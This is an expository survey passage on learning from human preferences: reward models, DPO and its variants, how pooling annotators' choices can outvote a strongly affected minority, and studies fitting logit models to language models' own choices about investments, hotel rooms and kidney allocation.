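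### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It first learns from a large body of text. Annotators then read a prompt with two possible answers and choose the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, r. This is a Bradley–Terry model with r as the utility and λ set to 1. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. A second round of training changes the language model to earn a higher average reward, minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original. (This β is a single number and has nothing to do with the weights β in earlier sections.) The best trade-off gives answer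 i the probability

π(i) = π₀(i)·exp(r_i/β) / Σ π₀(j)·exp(r_j/β)

where π₀ is the original model's probability. Matějka and McKay's formula for costly attention has the same form, with π₀ as the starting tendency and β as the temperature.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the step that makes this possible. Turning the formula round, the reward equals β·log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels. The choice probability becomes

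P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), with Δ = log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))

In this formula β is a sensitivity, because it multiplies the difference between the answers. It also still controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and 73% of annotators prefer A, which corresponds to a reward gap of one point. With β at 1, full training makes the model 2.7 times as likely to give A as B. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. The result is the same whether the other 27% made a mistake, disagreed or couldn't decide.

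### A minority that cares strongly

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which gives aid to low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

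For example, suppose 80% of students prefer a general answer by one point and 20% prefer the answer about the grant by eight points. The grant answer is better on average, by 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points. But the majority chooses the general answer 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the general answer gets 58% of all choices. The fitted reward therefore puts it ahead by 0.34 points. If the minority's preference were ten times as strong, the reward would barely change, because the minority already chooses the grant answer almost every time.

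Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators compare randomly chosen pairs, the pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of being preferred to another answer. The scores in the first kidney-exchange study also ranked by Borda count.

An answer's Borda count depends on its rivals. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, all without error. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward, even though most annotators rank A first. Without C, A would get the highest reward. Annotators also have a reason to misreport. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

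Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two aims. Marking down answers with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour the output of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. But a wide distribution does not show where the uncertainty comes from. In their framework, "hidden context" covers differences between annotators, differences in their instructions, and plain noise.

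### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They assume that each person has a fixed utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and that everyone chooses by a logit with the same λ (their β, the temperature). An alignment method's distortion is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method could give people only half the average utility that was possible.

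When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

however many people take part.

| λ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 20% |

More consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people prefer an answer. When λ is low, the logit curve is nearly straight over the possible range of utility gaps, so the share of people who choose an answer rises almost linearly with its average utility advantage. When λ is high, people with a moderate preference choose as predictably as people with a strong one, so their choices show only which answer they prefer. Thurstone's method had the same limitation when an observer always made the same choice.

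RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at least about λ and at most on the order of λ². If the model has to stay close to the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with λ. It can be unbounded at a fixed λ when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote. Its distortion stays at about λ/2 in all these settings.

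These are worst cases, and a real population could lose much less. The analysis also assumes that everyone has the same λ, so steadier answers indicate stronger preferences. If some annotators were more careless than others, the method would treat their carelessness as mild preference.

### The sign estimator

The minority in the college example loses because of how the logit weights people. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, RLHF recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is proportional to the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs, where p is their probability of choosing the first answer. On the pair about the grant, p(1 − p) is 0.197 for a student in the majority and 0.0003 for one in the minority.

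Their alternative is to find the utility function whose ranking agrees with as many of the annotators' choices as possible, ignoring the size of the gaps in utility. This recovers the order of the average utilities if people's departures from the average are symmetrical, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The answer with the higher average utility then wins more than half the votes in every pair. A mixed logit with normally distributed weights meets this condition.

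Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on "digital twins", simulated people modelled on real users, without assuming that their preferences were symmetrical. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights fell from 63° with standard RLHF to 41° with the estimator (zero would be perfect). The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%.

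The symmetry condition excludes the most worrying case for pooling, in which many people have a mild preference and a few have a strong one in the other direction, as in the college example. The general answer there still gets 58% of the choices, so the sign estimator, too, would rank it first. The method also can't separate disagreement from wavering. Increasing either symmetrical disagreement or logit error brings the vote closer to even without changing the winner, so the estimator's ranking stays the same and doesn't show how much of either is present.

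### MixDPO

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring the mixed logit into DPO by making β random:

P(A over B) = ∫ 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) f(β) dβ

The mixing distribution f is either log-normal or gamma, both of which are skewed and allow only positive values. Training fits f and the language model together.

Imai and colleagues trained two small language models on three sets of human comparisons. PRISM and Community Alignment contain prompts about values and come from varied groups of annotators. They included Anthropic HH, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, as a more uniform dataset for contrast. An AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers.

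| Training data | Language model | DPO, β = 0.1 | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

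Five of the 12 differences from DPO are statistically significant, and two of those five are losses. The log-normal version never did worse than DPO. The gamma version gained 11 points in one case on PRISM but lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. Imai and colleagues describe the gains on Anthropic HH as smaller, which is true only of the log-normal version.

MixDPO's gains may not come from the mixing, because training also changes the average β, which controls how strongly the model is pulled towards the original model. A fairer test would compare MixDPO with ordinary DPO at the average β that MixDPO learned.

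MixDPO assumes that annotators agree on which answer is better and differ only in how sharply they distinguish the two. Because β is always positive, no annotator can systematically prefer the answer with the lower reward, a limit that Imai and colleagues acknowledge. If half the public put waiting time first and half put medical benefit first, the model would represent this split as a weak shared preference.

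The MixDPO paper also suggests that the variance of β measures how diverse the preferences in a dataset are. As expected, the variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed higher on the other two datasets. But the data give only indirect evidence about this variance. Suppose half the annotators have a β of 0.2 and half have a β of 5. When Δ is 1, they choose the better answer 77% of the time, as they would if everyone had a β of 1.22. When Δ is 2, the mixed group chooses it 80% of the time and the uniform group 92%, but the analyst has to estimate Δ from the same choices. MixDPO also averages over β separately for each comparison, without linking the answers that came from one person. The variance could therefore come from some annotators being steadier than others, or from annotators being steadier on some questions than on others.

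### Noise that varies by annotator or prompt

Other researchers try to predict who will be noisy, or on which questions. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give everyone the same reward function but let sensitivity depend on an annotator's characteristics, such as age or education:

U = λ(x)·r + ε

Choices depend only on the product of λ and r, so the data alone cannot determine the scale of either one. Liu and colleagues fix the scale by assuming that part of λ(x), where x stands for the characteristics, is a known function, and they estimate the rest from the data. Their method also produces confidence intervals for the rewards, which a chatbot can use to choose the answer whose interval has the highest lower bound.

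The model cannot represent differences in values. If older annotators consistently preferred answers that younger ones disliked, the model could fit this pattern only by giving one group a λ near or below zero. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative λ as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. That interpretation makes sense when annotators check facts, but on a question such as who should get a kidney, it would treat people with a minority moral view as consistently wrong.

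Khorasani and colleagues let the noise depend on the prompt, since annotators will probably find some questions less clear than others:

U = r + q·ε

The probability of choosing A over B then depends on (r_A − r_B)/q. Doubling both the rewards for a prompt and its q leaves this probability unchanged, so choices between two answers identify only this standardised gap. Rewards and q are therefore confounded within each prompt, just as the weights and λ are.

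To get round this problem, Khorasani and colleagues use annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred an answer. Each rating becomes a margin, m, which the reward gap should exceed, and the score for a comparison is (r_A − r_B − m)/q. They prove that knowing these scores and the margins is enough to determine q, unless the margins could be differences between fixed numbers assigned to the answers. For example, margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C could come from assigning 2 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C, so q stays unknown. If the margin for A over C were 1, no such numbers would exist. Adding the scores for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third would then cancel the rewards and leave −1/q, which gives q.

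The proof doesn't apply directly to the training data, because annotators' ratings don't reveal the scores and most prompts have only one pair of answers. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a network to predict q from features of the prompt. They warn that its estimates may reflect annotators' uncertainty, the difficulty of the task or errors in their own models. A version that also corrects for answer length beat a matching DPO model on 68% of 400 test prompts and 65% of 800, according to an automated judge. This shows that the full method is useful, but some of the improvement could come from the margins or the length correction.

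### What a second answer adds

Preference datasets often don't record who gave which answer, so an analyst effectively has one comparison per person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights, but not how much people differ. With two comparisons from each person, the analyst can recover the entire distribution of weights.

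The first result is compatible with the finding by Gölz and colleagues that one comparison per person cannot guarantee the best average utility, because Ge and colleagues make different assumptions. They require utility to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, and they rescale everyone's weights to the same overall size. Nobody can then care more than anybody else, which rules out the strongly affected minority. They also assume that the analyst can ask about any combination of features.

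The second result is more useful here. It depends on each person keeping the same weights for both comparisons, as in the standard mixed logit. The analyst can check that assumption by asking each person the same question twice and counting how many change their answer, as in the kidney experiments. This check isn't possible with only one anonymous answer per person, however large the dataset.

Pooled answers can at least show that a single reward with logit error is the wrong model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each by two to one. Under logit error, each of these preferences implies a reward gap of log 2. No set of rewards fits, because the gaps around the cycle must add up to zero and these add up to 3·log 2.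 The three majority shares total 200%, the most that Block and Marschak's condition allows for a mix of rankings. Three equal groups with the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 would produce this pattern without any errors, and so would a single group whose members each switched at random between those rankings. A cycle in plentiful data is therefore evidence against a single reward with logit error, but it doesn't show whether the conflict is between people or within them.

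Dong and colleagues also find that a more detailed description of the answers can make the problem worse. A crude description treats some answers as identical, which loses information but hides some of the cycles. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes and sushi, an intermediate level of detail often fitted best.

With many answers from the same person, a system could try to learn that person's preferences. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do this from examples in its prompt. They prove that it can fail even with unlimited choices, and that adding response times solves the problem. But the proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer that can apply only a linear calculation to its summary of the choices, so it doesn't support their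 conclusion that the task is impossible from choices alone. An ordinary logit fitted to one person's answers would recover the weights if λ is set to 1 and the questions are varied enough.

### Language models as choosers

Researchers have also applied the logit model to language models themselves. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and samples a token with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a random-utility model, because it is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each score and picking the token with the highest total. Economists assumed Gumbel noise in human choices mostly because it was convenient, but in language models it follows from the way they sample tokens.

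The user sets the temperature τ, so the analyst knows it. If the model's weights are public, the analyst can also get the scores from a single run, before any sampling noise. When studying a person, the analyst sees only choices and has to infer utility and noise together.

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks by answering with one letter. They assumed each investment's score is κ·(μ − aR) plus a constant, where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is the standard deviation squared plus μ squared, and a measures risk aversion. The estimate of a was positive for every model, ranging from 0.003 to 0.011.

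One of their examples compares an investment with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10% to one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 20%. Their estimates imply that, at a temperature of 1, Ministral 3 would choose the riskier investment about 55% of the time and Gemma 4 more than 99.9% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 would raise Ministral's rate to about 90% without changing its preferences. Even when τ is known, the scores don't show why Ministral's gap between the two investments is so small. A small κ could mean that the model puts little weight on money or that it distinguishes poorly between investments.

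Inconsistency also has sources other than temperature. When both letters labelled the same investment, GPT-4o gave one letter nearly all the probability. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders to remove the effect of position before estimating preferences. Adding a third option worse than both others changed the odds between the original two in every model. The sampling formula guarantees IIA within one prompt, but an extra option changes the prompt and therefore the scores. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely.

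In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked language models to make 240 choices between hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and four other features. The researchers fitted a plain logit to each model's answers, then divided each feature's weight by the weight on price to get the model's willingness to pay for that feature. They argue that a mixed logit would be inappropriate because one model with one set of instructions is not a population.

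The larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave interpretable results, and their willingness to pay was generally higher than that of hotel guests in an earlier study. Describing the user as a student on a budget lowered it, and describing the user as a business traveller whose company was paying raised it. Several smaller models always picked the first room or seemed to prefer higher prices.

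Reusens and colleagues set the temperature to 0, at which a model always picks the token with the highest score. They attribute the remaining variability to sampling noise, but sampling should add almost no noise at that setting. The error term in their logit must therefore mostly represent whatever a weighted sum of the features leaves out, such as the order of the rooms. McFadden interpreted the randomness in people's choices the same way.

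### Kidney dilemmas for language models

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked eight language models to make 14 of the choices between patients from McElfresh and colleagues' work. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. At a temperature of 1, the models went against their own majority choice in between 0.2% and 6.3% of their answers. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

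This comparison is imperfect because the human figure combines disagreement between people with each person's own inconsistency, while repeated answers from one model contain no disagreement between individuals. A fairer benchmark is one person answering the same question repeatedly. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on controversial ones. By that standard, the models look unusually consistent only on the controversial pairs.

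Raising the temperature could hide the difference. If a single token determines the choice, a model that picks the less popular patient 0.24% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so about 18% of the time at a temperature of 4. The overall rate would be close to the human one, but all the variation would be sampling noise.

The models also weighed the criteria differently. In Freedman and colleagues' comparison of eight patients, people generally put youth ahead of light drinking but made exceptions. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Such answers set only a minimum for the weight on the leading criterion, so they can't be used to estimate the rate at which a model trades one criterion for the other.

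When the options included flipping a coin, people chose it across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77% on forced choices and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was also an option. A simple decision tree scored 78% and 64%, so the language model had no clear advantage.

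After training, the models did toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed. Random tossing would give similar figures. If people tossed a coin in 30% of cases and a model tossed one at random in 20%, then 70% of the model's tosses would be in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and it would miss 80% of the people's tosses. The training examples described the patients but not the person answering, so the models could learn roughly how often people hesitate without learning who hesitates or over which patients.
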